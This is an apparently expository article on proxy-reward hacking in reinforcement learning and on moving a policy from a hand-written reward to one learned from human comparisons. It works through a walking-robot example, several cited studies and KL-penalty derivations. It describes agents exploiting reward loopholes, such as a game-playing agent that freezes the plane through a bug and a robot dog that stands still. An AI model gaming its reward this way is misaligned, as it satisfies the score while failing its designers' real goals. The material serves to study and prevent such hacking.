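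$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[\frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a) - \bar r_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}\cdot\frac{r(s,a) - \bar r}{\sigma}\right] > 0.$$

Bars denote averages under the base policy and $\sigma$ denotes a standard deviation, so $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward. The proxy is *hackable* if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. This is a stricter condition than misspecification, which requires only that the maximising policy earns less true reward than the best possible policy.

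The correlation can break because it is an average over what the base policy does. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so that situation contributes almost nothing to $\rho$, however badly the proxy scores it. Training then changes which situations occur, and it favours those with high proxy scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same problem by splitting a reward into two parts,

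$$r_{\text{proxy}} = \alpha\,q + (1-\alpha)\,s,$$

where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is a spurious feature and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. In ordinary behaviour $s$ may rise and fall with $q$, which makes the score look reliable. A policy that maximises the score can then raise $s$ at the expense of $q$.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the damage by training a policy that imitated human driving to maximize mean speed. The true reward fell from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands, the median of five runs), whereas training on the true reward raised it to −0.93. True reward also collapsed in simulations of a pandemic and of insulin dosing. The researchers had tuned the training to make sure hacking occurred, so these results don't show how bad it usually is. A learned reward model for a language model failed in the same way.

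They also proved a limit on the damage. With $J$ now meaning average reward per time step,

$$\frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy spends half its time in a situation where the base policy spends 1% of its time. Then $\chi^2$ is about 24, and the proxy score must rise by about three standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement.

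Penalising $\chi^2$ divergence from the base policy during training worked well in the traffic simulation, where the true reward reached −1.15. But this penalty needs a competent base policy, which a proxy stage is meant to create. The bound guarantees nothing if the base policy is an untrained Walker, because a walking robot spends nearly all its time in states that the untrained policy never reaches.

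### Two standards for a proxy

A hand-written reward used only for the first stage of training just needs to score passable behaviour above poor behaviour, so that training moves the policy from one to the other. It doesn't need to rank the passable behaviours correctly, because people's comparisons will do that later. If the policy that maximises the reward were going to be deployed, the highest-scoring behaviour would also have to be the right one.

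The table below extends the earlier Walker example. The proxy is speed plus uprightness, and the true reward subtracts footfall force.

| Behaviour | Speed | Uprightness | Footfall force | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on the floor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shuffling | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Softer gait | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Heavy-footed gait | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
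| Headlong leaping | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

This proxy is useless for deployment because the behaviour it scores highest is worse than shuffling, but it works well for the first stage. Training that gets from the floor to either gait gives the owners something worth comparing, so it doesn't matter that the proxy ranks the two gaits in the wrong order.

A proxy can fail even the lower standard while having a good optimum. Standing still, with no speed and an uprightness of 1, scores 1.0 under this proxy, just below shuffling. If the designer doubled the weight on uprightness, standing still would score 2.0 and shuffling 1.9. The softer gait would score 2.8, but a policy that improves by small steps might never reach it, because its first attempts at walking would lower its score.

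### When to stop the proxy stage

If the proxy is only reliable for separating poor behaviour from passable behaviour, training on it should stop once the behaviour is passable. In practice, the designer saves copies of the policy at regular intervals, watches clips from each, and stops at the first copy whose clips people can usefully compare on the qualities the proxy leaves out. For Walker, the test might be crossing a room without falling in nine runs out of ten. The proxy score can't serve as the test, because in the table it rises from 1.9 to 2.6 while the true reward drops from 1.7 to 0.4.

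One of the Riverraid experiments shows the pattern that the rule relies on. The true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy underweighted smoothness. As Pan and colleagues trained longer, both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell. This proxy had looked harmless when they varied only network size.

The designer has to watch the clips because automatic warnings are unreliable. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. A useless detector would score 50% on their measure. Theirs scored between 45% and 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The correlation between proxy and true reward was not a reliable warning either. It was usually lower after training than near the start, but in most cases it stayed high even where hacking occurred.

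Stopping early does not seem to spoil the comparisons. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained video-game racing agents and needed a judge to choose among them. They trained each candidate for 300 epochs, against 1,500 for a finished agent, and found that these policies were usually good enough to compare. A designer who does stop too soon can train the saved copy further on the proxy.

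The rule works only if passable behaviour appears before the exploit. In another Riverraid experiment, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level, where it survives without moving or firing. Pan and colleagues do not report how early in training this happened, but freezing requires far less skill than flying down a river. An agent that finds the bug first never produces a passable clip, so the designer never reaches a stopping point. The robot dog that learned to keep quiet by standing still is a similar case.

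Stopping even earlier would not help in these cases, because the early copies are unskilled too. The problem is that the formula scores failing without trying at least as highly as an unskilled attempt. A designer can check for this before training by working out the scores for doing nothing, for failing in the easiest way, and for making a real but unskilled attempt, which should score highest. Riverraid's proxy would have needed a term for distance flown.

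The hand-written reward doesn't have to be as good for the first stage of training as it would for deployment. A reward that ranks crashing above staying parked is unacceptable for a car on the road, but in a simulator it may do little harm to the first stage, because a car that crashes has at least been driving. A reward that ranks staying parked above driving badly would ruin that stage.

### How often proxies agree with people

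Evidence on how often a formula agrees with human preferences comes mostly from studies of formulas intended as a final reward or a measure of quality. In 2020, researchers commonly judged automatic summaries by ROUGE, the word-overlap formula. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary that a hired labeller preferred, when both summaries came from the same model.

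| Model that wrote the summaries | ROUGE and a labeller agree | Two labellers agree | Largest reward model and a labeller agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example summaries, 1.3 billion parameters | 57.7% | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| Trained on example summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | 56.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 49.9% | 60.4% | 62.3% |

On the best model's summaries, ROUGE agreed with the labellers no more often than chance. The labellers also agreed with each other less often on these summaries, so part of ROUGE's drop reflects harder choices, but they still agreed more often than chance.

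Stiennon and colleagues then optimised ROUGE directly. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from a model trained on examples, and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with learned reward models, though those also failed under heavy optimisation. The results suggest using ROUGE lightly in a first stage and then dropping it. Hand-written rewards have since become important for language models in tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

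The drone study found similarly low agreement in robotics. Merk and colleagues had the designer of their reward formula compare 1,000 pairs of flights, which took nearly five hours. Leaving out ties, the designer's choices agreed with the formula 60.7% of the time. The designer knew the task, so misunderstanding it can't explain the gap. Merk and colleagues think people judge a loop as a whole, by its smoothness and timing, which a sum of moment-by-moment terms captures badly. Because the study had only one judge, it can't show how often two people would have agreed.

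Yet a policy trained on that formula alone flew the loops on a real drone. The formula matched its designer's preferences only three times in five, but it was good enough to teach the skill, as the lower standard predicts. Training on comparisons without the formula also worked, but in simulation the policies often failed to get beyond an initial half-flip. Merk and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a hand-written reward to guide exploration. That is plausible, though training on the formula wasn't reliably steady either. Policies trained on it averaged a score of 432 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 191.

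Agreement can also help a designer choose between proxies. Ma and colleagues had a language model write racing rewards as weighted sums of readable terms. The benchmark was GT Sophy, an agent that had beaten top human players of the game. Its reward has eight terms, including progress, collisions and sudden steering, and experts had refined it over time. In each round the system wrote ten rewards and kept the five with the highest alignment score,

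$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2P - n}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons collected so far and $P$ is the number that the reward ranks the same way as the judge. The score is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for a coin toss. The drone formula would score 0.21.

After four rounds, all ten runs of the system had produced an agent that stayed within the limits on collisions and leaving the track, and three of the ten finished higher on average than GT Sophy. The filter probably contributed little, because Ma and colleagues found that it predicted which agents the judge would prefer only after about 100 comparisons, and their runs collected at most 40. Human feedback between rounds mattered more, since only three runs met the limits without it. The method saves a designer's time but not computing time. GT Sophy takes about ten days to train, so training the 20 trial agents in each run for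 a fifth as long would take roughly 40 machine-days.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a good final policy either. The researchers adjusted the weights of two poor rewards until they correlated almost perfectly with a good one, but performance could still fall short. In one case, the agent placed better in races but collided more often.

Sampling error explains much of the need for 100 comparisons. If a proxy agrees with people 60% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is about 15 percentage points after 10 comparisons and 5 after 100, so distinguishing two proxies of similar quality takes many judgements. Checking whether a proxy meets the lower standard should take far fewer, because a suitable proxy ought to be right almost every time when one clip is poor and the other passable. A proxy that guessed at random would get at least 18 of 20 such pairs right only about once in 5,000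 attempts.

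## Switching from one reward to the other

Once Walker's clips are worth comparing, the designer collects a first batch of comparisons, fits a reward model to them and stops using the proxy. The learning algorithm still holds records and predictions built under the proxy. The new reward may also have a different scale, and the reward model has trained only on clips from the proxy stage. Each of these three problems can damage the skill learned from the proxy.

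### Old labels in stored experience

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a record of past time steps that they train on repeatedly. Each entry holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Just after the switch, every reward in the buffer is still a proxy reward. In Walker's buffer, the heavy-footed gait still has a reward of 2.1 and the softer gait 1.9, although their true rewards are 1.3 and 1.7. If the designer keeps the old entries unchanged, the policy trains on a mixture of the two rewards, which at first is nearly all proxy.

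*PEBBLE* solves this by relabelling. Whenever the reward model changes, the algorithm uses it to recompute every reward in the buffer. The states and actions stay valid, because a new score doesn't change how Walker's leg moved. On the four-legged walking task, relabelling improved performance significantly even without the exploration stage. The old labels in that test came from earlier versions of the same reward model. Labels from a hand-written formula would probably differ more from the new ones, so relabelling should matter more after a proxy stage.

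However, the new labels are only as accurate as the reward model. Walker's buffer contains many falls from early in the proxy stage, but the owners have compared only walking clips, so the reward model's scores for falling could be almost anything. The designer can delete the oldest entries or add low-scored examples of falling, as Muslimani and Taylor did with random behaviour.

Another option is to train without a buffer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used algorithms that learn from the current policy's latest behaviour and then discard it, because they handle a changing reward better. These algorithms need much more practice, since the policy uses each recording only briefly.

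### Value estimates for the old reward

Most of these algorithms also train a *value function*, a second network that predicts how much total reward will follow from an action. The policy shifts towards actions with high predicted values, so a wrong prediction steers it the wrong way. A typical update moves the prediction $Q(s,a)$, for action $a$ in state $s$, towards

$$\text{target} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

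where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Relabelling corrects $r(s,a)$ but leaves $Q(s',a')$ unchanged. Suppose the scores in the Walker example are rewards per time step and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A gait that earns $r$ at every step then has a value of $100r$. At the end of the proxy stage, the heavy gait has a value of 210 and the softer gait 190. Under the owners' reward, the values should be 130 and 170. But the first update sets the heavy gait's value to 1.3 + 0.99 × 210, which is 209.2. If the algorithm updates every prediction once per pass, each error shrinks by only 1% per pass. The softer gait's value overtakes the heavy gait's after 41 passes, and until then the value function still pushes the policy towards stamping.

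With neural networks, the predictions can also collapse. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained policies on fixed sets of recordings, then discarded the recordings and continued training the policies on their own attempts. On a simulated kitchen task, two standard methods dropped to almost 0% success at the start of this second stage and never recovered. A third dropped, recovered and then struggled to improve on its starting level.

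The cause was a chain of bad predictions. Training on recordings is designed to give low values to actions that the recordings don't contain, so that the policy doesn't choose them without evidence. When practice began, the policy encountered unfamiliar situations, and these low values entered the targets for the new data. Each new round of targets was computed from the lowered predictions, so the values kept falling. The policy had lost its skill by the time they recovered.

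Zhou and colleagues' remedy, WSRL, begins with a warm-up in which the policy acts for 5,000 steps without changing, filling the empty buffer with its own behaviour. Ordinary training then starts, with no built-in pessimism about unfamiliar actions. Performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly. Without the warm-up, results in three environments were worse or much more variable. Keeping the trained policy was crucial for fast learning on the kitchen tasks. Keeping the value function helped most on maze tasks and made no difference on some others.

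The reward never changed in these experiments, so they are only an analogy for removing a proxy. A policy trained in a simulator also lacks the deliberate pessimism that triggered the collapse. But it is still dangerous to let the policy follow a value function that is wrong about the data it is about to receive. For Walker, the designer could record a few thousand steps with the policy frozen, label them with the new reward, and train only the value function until its predictions settle. This goes further than WSRL, which starts training both networks together after the warm-up.

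The designer could instead discard the value function. *PEBBLE* does this after its exploration stage, keeping the policy and training a new value function from scratch. The new value function retains nothing from the old reward, but its first predictions are close to random, and they can also ruin a good policy.

### Starting the reward model from the old reward

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RIME* that performance dropped sharply when *PEBBLE* moved from exploration to learning from comparisons, especially when some comparisons were wrong. A new reward model trained on a few unreliable comparisons gives biased scores, a new value function learns from those scores, and the policy loses what it learned during exploration.

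Their remedy is to give the reward model a *warm start*. During the first stage, the reward model learns to reproduce the first-stage reward, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

$$r_{\text{scaled}} = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{3\sigma_r},\; -1+\delta,\; 1-\delta\right).$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the first-stage reward, $\delta$ is a small positive number, and clipping replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. When the comparisons begin, the reward model is already consistent with the value function, so the algorithm can keep both. The comparisons then change the reward gradually. With 30% of the answers wrong, Walker and the four-legged robot lost less performance at the switch and recovered faster.

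RIME also filters the comparisons, ignoring answers that strongly contradict the reward model and reversing the most extreme ones. The table shows Walker's average score, out of 1,000, with a simulated judge and five runs per method.

| Method | 10% of answers wrong | 30% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE* | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 |
| *PEBBLE* with a warm start | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 |
| RIME without the warm start | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 |
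| RIME | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 |

The warm start alone added 72 and 52 points, less than the spread between runs. It helped much more when combined with the filter, which needs a sensible reward model to detect bad answers. So the table is stronger evidence that the combination helps than that a smooth switch helps on its own.

The first stage in RIME rewarded exploration rather than performance on a task. If the designer warm-started Walker's reward model from the proxy, training on the owners' comparisons would have to correct the proxy's mistakes. The proxy's scores would remain wherever the comparisons provided no information. The switch would be smoother, but the designer would lose the main advantage of discarding the formula.

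### Rewards on different scales

A reward model's scores can spread over almost any range early in training. Suppose the proxy's scores differ by about 2 between good and bad gaits, while the new reward model's differ by 0.2. Many algorithms add a small bonus for varied actions to keep the policy exploring. If the designer set the bonus to suit the proxy, it now counts for ten times as much relative to the reward, and Walker may start to wobble. A KL penalty set for the proxy would also count for ten times as much, holding the policy closer to its old behaviour.

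Christiano and colleagues normalised the reward model's scores to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, which keeps the bonus and the penalty in proportion whenever the reward model changes. They left most other settings at their usual values but adjusted the exploration bonus on the robot tasks, because their algorithm can explore too little when the reward is changing. That risk seems greater after a proxy stage, when the policy may have settled on a single gait.

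The arbitrary zero point can still cause problems after normalisation. If an episode ends when Walker falls, and walking earns −0.2 per step, walking for 1,000 steps earns a total of −200, while falling at step 10 earns −2. The policy would therefore learn to fall over. Giving every episode the same length, whether or not the robot falls, removes this incentive.

### An abrupt switch or a gradual one

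An abrupt switch makes all the value estimates wrong at once. A gradual one gives them time to adjust, but the policy goes on training partly on the proxy. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, studied both kinds of switch using two hand-written rewards, one for the task and one for qualities such as smooth movement. The robot trains on

$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behaviour}},$$

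where $w$ is 0 in the first stage. When the task reward stops improving, $w$ rises to its target value, either immediately or along a straight or curved path. The buffer stores both rewards separately, so the algorithm can work out the correct label for any $w$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), an earlier version of the method, switched directly to the full reward.

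Learning the task first worked much better than training on the full reward from the start. On four simulated manipulation tasks with a target weight of 0.25, average success rose from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a mobile robot, it rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. Ding and colleagues saw a similar conflict with their robot hands. When they penalized torque and energy from the beginning, average success on four tasks was 45%, compared with 71% for the task reward alone, and the hands never opened the bottle.

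These results support teaching the skill before refining it, but in Freitag's method the task reward remains throughout. Freitag and colleagues suggest that this overlap may make a sudden switch less disruptive than a change between unrelated tasks. A learned reward overlaps with the proxy only as far as people value what the proxy rewards. Walker's owners value speed and uprightness, so the overlap there should be substantial.

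Waiting for the first reward to stop improving before switching is also riskier when that reward is a flawed proxy. The method switches when the task reward levels off at more than 1.5 times what a random policy earns. Walker's proxy might keep rising until the robot is leaping headlong across the room, so watching clips is still the better way to decide when to switch.

Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, faded out a proxy in favour of a learned reward. Their training reward was

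$$r_{\text{train}} = \lambda_t\,r_{\text{proxy}} + \hat r, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{T-t}{T}\,\lambda_0,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $t$ is the current time step, $T$ is the last one and $\lambda_0$ is the proxy's starting weight. The weight falls in a straight line and reaches zero only at the end. The comparisons run alongside the proxy from early in training, so the method overlaps the two stages instead of running one after the other.

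In their simulated task, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. The proxy was the negative distance from spoon to mouth, which does not account for how the person wants to be fed. The hidden score rewarded food that reached the mouth and penalised spills, fast movements, strong forces and food that entered the mouth too quickly. A script used this score to answer 50,000 comparisons between complete attempts. A person would need about 139 hours to answer that many at 10 seconds each.

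Over three runs, the method performed almost as well as training directly on the hidden score and better than training on comparisons alone. This held for a version built on *PEBBLE* and for one that learned only from current behaviour. Training on the proxy alone did poorly; the proxy was a bad final goal, but it was evidently useful as a guide. The method also performed well when the script got 10% of its answers wrong or gave more weight to the end of each attempt.

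Liu and Chen warn that a large $\lambda$ held throughout training could bias the result towards the proxy. They did not test a constant weight, so this is an argument, not a finding, but the Walker example shows how it could happen. Leaping scores 2.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward, while the softer gait scores 1.9 and 1.7. Even with a perfect reward model, leaping wins whenever

$$2.6\lambda + 0.4 > 1.9\lambda + 1.7,$$

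which means whenever $\lambda$ is above about 1.86. With a starting weight of 15, which Liu and Chen used in their *PEBBLE* version, a straight-line schedule would favour leaping for the first 88% of training. With a starting weight of 1, it would never favour leaping. The right weight depends on the scale of both rewards, and distances of a metre or less may need a large multiplier to have any effect.

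They also compared the straight-line schedule with an exponential one,

$$\lambda_t = (1-\rho)^t\,\lambda_0.$$

With $\rho$ at 0.00001, the proxy loses half its weight in about 69,000 steps, less than 1% of the training run. With $\rho$ at 0.000001, this takes ten times as long. Liu and Chen recommend the slower exponential decay or a linear decay, because learning the task from the proxy takes time. They found that the starting weight needed careful tuning under either schedule.

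The fast schedule resembles an abrupt switch, but it removes the proxy before the robot has learned to feed. Its poor performance therefore isn't evidence against an abrupt switch after a successful proxy stage, which Liu and Chen did not test. The better choice probably depends on what is wrong with the proxy. Moving the spoon to the mouth is part of feeding someone well, so extra training on that proxy does little harm. If the proxy's best behaviour is harmful, as with Walker's leaping, a slow fade cancels the benefit of stopping the proxy stage early. In that case, an abrupt switch seems safer, provided the value function has time to adjust.

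### What the comparisons have to cover

When the proxy reward is removed, the policy also loses all the correct behavior it learned from it, unless the new reward encourages that behavior too. Ding and colleagues' robot hands are an example. The first round of comparisons used about 12,300 recordings from the task-trained policies, and raters judged only how human the movements looked. The reward model's input was limited to the hands' joint positions and commands over about a third of a second. It excluded the ball or bottle so that the model could score hand movements in any task.

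When the researchers added this learned score to the task reward, they multiplied it by the average size of the task reward so that the two stayed in proportion during training. They also tried removing the task reward and using the learned score with a KL penalty, as in the pipeline described here. On three tasks, the learned score rose and the hands learned to move naturally, but task performance became very poor, and a stronger penalty did not help.

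This failure is partly due to the design of the reward model, which could not have detected a dropped ball. The question put to the judges would also have caused trouble, since an elegant miss can look more human than a clumsy catch. For Walker, the owners should therefore judge the whole behaviour, not just its noise. Some of the clips they compare should also show the robot standing still or walking too slowly. Otherwise the reward model won't learn to reward speed, and the robot can make the least noise by not moving.

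Even with the task reward in place, tuning the hands lowered average success on the 17 training tasks from 55% to 47%. But the learned score carried over to new tasks. On four that it had not been trained on, judges preferred the tuned policy in 24.9% of trials and the original in 13.0%, with no clear preference in the rest. Success on those four tasks was almost unchanged, at 47% compared with 48%.

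### Why the comparisons must continue

The first reward model is trained only on behaviour from the proxy stage, and the preference stage immediately starts to change that behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy dropped sharply when the behaviour it was scoring changed from random actions to those of a trained policy. Their method, HERON, replaces the human judge with a ranked list of measurements. For traffic lights, it might compare queue lengths first, and waiting times only if the queues were similar.

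A proxy stage prevents that jump, because the reward model's first clips already show a trained policy, but it doesn't prevent later ones. Bukharin and colleagues warn that a policy trained on a hand-written reward can also supply a biased sample of behaviour. Suppose Walker's owners have compared only heavy and soft footsteps, and the reward model has learned to penalise impact. The policy might then learn to drag its feet, which avoids impacts altogether. No clip has shown this, so the reward model may score it highly until an owner sees it and objects.

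Gaps in the early clips may also explain the endless rallies Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong when they collected all 5,500 simulated answers at the start of training. Early in training, the agent loses almost every point, so the reward model can learn from its clips that losing is bad, but the clips contain few examples of winning.

Repeated rounds also mattered for the robot hands. After one round, judges preferred the new policies in 25.1% of trials and the originals in 22.2%, hardly a difference. After four rounds, the figures were 35.7% and 13.4%. Fresher clips can't explain all of the improvement, because the later policies also had more comparisons and more training. Still, a designer who stopped after the first round would have concluded that the comparisons barely worked.

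Comparisons can become less frequent as training goes on. In the traffic experiments, Bukharin and colleagues retrained the reward model often at first and then at longer and longer intervals, which saved computing time. The same schedule would suit Walker's owners, because the gait should change fastest just after the switch. They could judge many clips in the first days and only a few each week once the gait had settled, and add a round whenever the robot started doing something new.

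## How a replaced reward can still shape the final policy

Walker may still stamp even if the switch goes smoothly and the owners keep judging fresh clips. The proxy stage may be responsible, but the owners may also have given stamping little weight, or the stamping may be due to chance in that run. To tell these explanations apart, the designer has to measure the carry-over from the proxy stage.

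### Measuring carry-over

Let $F(\pi)$ be the policy that a preference stage produces when it starts from the policy $\pi$, and let $m$ be anything the designer can measure, such as footfall force or true reward. The carry-over in $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(F(\pi_{\text{proxy}}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m(F(\pi_{\text{other}}))\big].$$

Each average covers repeated training runs, because two runs from the same start can differ by chance. Both branches get the same number of comparisons, the same training time and the same settings. But each branch collects comparisons on its own clips, so the two may end up with different reward models. To measure only the policy's contribution, the designer can train both branches on one fixed reward model.

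Carry-over is harmful if it lowers the true reward, but one proxy stage can leave both a skill and a flaw. In a hypothetical case, a Walker that started from the proxy falls once an hour and lands with a force of 0.6, while one that started from demonstrations falls six times an hour and lands with a force of 0.3. The owners want to keep the first Walker's steadiness but remove its stamping. The proxy-trained Walker's flaws show up only when it is compared with another competent walker. It would look like a success next to a robot that started untrained and never learned to walk.

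In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, an earlier training stage had a large effect on the final policy, although that stage used imitation rather than a proxy reward. They trained one language model directly on human comparisons, and another on human-written summaries first and then on comparisons. The first model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, compared with 6% and 30% for the second.

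This carry-over was harmful by some measures but not others. The imitation stage raised ROUGE scores, but labellers preferred the model trained without it in 80% of comparisons on posts and 74% on news. That model was also more accurate: 26 of its 30 summaries of posts contained no unsupported statements, compared with 11 of 30 for the model trained with the imitation stage. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, so the preference figures may overstate the difference in quality.

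### When the starting point should not matter

A proxy stage should arguably do no lasting harm if the policy keeps trying every behaviour, the learned reward is correct, no penalty ties the policy to an earlier policy, and training lasts long enough. Under these conditions, training should find the best behaviour from any starting point.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a version of this for a softmax policy, which stores an adjustable number, called a logit, for each action in each state and chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. If training can begin in every state, following the exact gradient of the expected reward leads to the best policy from any initial logits. A softmax policy never gives an action zero probability, so training can always make the best action likely again, however rare the proxy stage has made it.

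Recovery can take a long time, though. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that in a problem with a single state, the shortfall after $t$ updates is at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. They illustrate this with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% is close to the best policy after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, training takes more than 7,000 updates to escape from the second-best action.

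The update rule explains the delay. Each update changes an action's logit by

$$\eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. From the bad start the average is 0.149, so the best action's logit rises by 0.0085$\eta$ and the second-best action's by 0.0376$\eta$. The second-best action grows over four times as fast simply because the policy chooses it more often. Once it dominates, the average reward is almost 0.9, and the best action's advantage of 0.1 counts for very little when multiplied by its tiny probability. A proxy stage that leaves Walker with a decent but heavy gait may put it in a similar position.

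Training "long enough" can take exponentially many updates. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs problems where this happens even with exact gradients and equal starting probabilities. The guarantee can also fail when actions share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In an example from *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), training from some starting points never reaches the best action. These cases are deliberately hard, but they mean the theorem gives little assurance about Walker.

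### A penalty that preserves the proxy

If the preference stage includes a KL penalty, the proxy can influence the final policy even after unlimited training. For a single prompt or situation, training with the penalty maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. The coverage guarantee relied on the form of the best policy under this penalty, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few steps. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition, take the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$, and set it to zero:

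$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Rearranging this shows that $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, so

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Now apply the result twice. The proxy stage uses the base policy as its reference and a penalty of $\beta_1$, which gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{r_{\text{proxy}}/\beta_1}$. The preference stage uses $\pi_1$ as its reference and a penalty of $\beta_2$. Its best policy is therefore

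$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta_2}\right).$$

The designer has removed the proxy from the reward, but the proxy is still in the exponent with its full weight. More training won't remove it, because this policy is already the optimum.

The table works this out for three gaits that the base policy uses equally often, with $\beta_1 = 0.5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$.

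| Gait | Proxy reward | Learned reward | Share after the proxy stage | Final share, reference is the proxy-trained policy | Final share, reference is the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0 | 2 | 2% | 9% | 67% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 12% | 24% | 24% |
| Heavy | 2 | 0 | 87% | 67% | 9% |

With the proxy-trained policy as the reference, Walker still uses people's least-preferred gait two-thirds of the time, but changing only the reference reverses the result.

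Let A be the gait that people prefer and B the gait that the proxy prefers. If the base policy uses both equally, A ends up more common than B only when

$$\frac{\hat r(A) - \hat r(B)}{\beta_2} > \frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(B) - r_{\text{proxy}}(A)}{\beta_1}.$$

For the soft and heavy gaits, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.5 makes all three gaits equally common, and lowering it to 0.25 raises the soft gait's share to 87%.

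If the proxy stage had no KL penalty, the designer can replace the right side with $\log\big(\pi_1(B)/\pi_1(A)\big)$, which depends only on how often the proxy-trained policy uses each gait. If Walker uses the soft gait once in a million runs and the heavy one almost always, this log ratio is about 13.8. A difference of 2 in learned reward then outweighs it only if $\beta_2$ is below about 0.14.

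*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that the penalised objective has a single best policy. With enough training, the final policy therefore depends on the reference policy but not on the starting parameters. A designer can keep the skilled parameters from the proxy stage and choose a different reference. Using the base policy as the reference works well for a language model, whose base policy already writes coherent text. Walker's base policy flails on the floor, so penalising departures from it would be worse than using no penalty.

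Walker's designer could instead update the reference policy during training. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses a scheme in which each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. After $k$ rounds with the same learned reward, the policy is proportional to $\pi_1 e^{k\hat r/\beta_2}$, so the learned reward counts $k$ times and the proxy only once. In the example, the three gaits are equally likely after two rounds, and the soft gait has a probability of 67% after three. But the policy can drift far from the behaviour people have judged, so each round needs new human comparisons.

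*FDPP* shows that weakening the penalty can hurt performance on the original task. A robot policy first learned from demonstrations to push a T-shaped block to a target. A person then compared 1,024 pairs of images to teach it to keep the pusher out of one part of the workspace. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the policy hardly changed. As the weight fell towards zero, the policy followed the new preference more closely, but at small weights it became much worse at pushing the block. In the main comparison, success fell from 98% to 90%, and the average run grew from 58 steps to 120 because the pusher had to take a detour. In a block-stacking task, where the preferences for neat stacks agreed with the goal, success rose from 88% to 92% or 96%.

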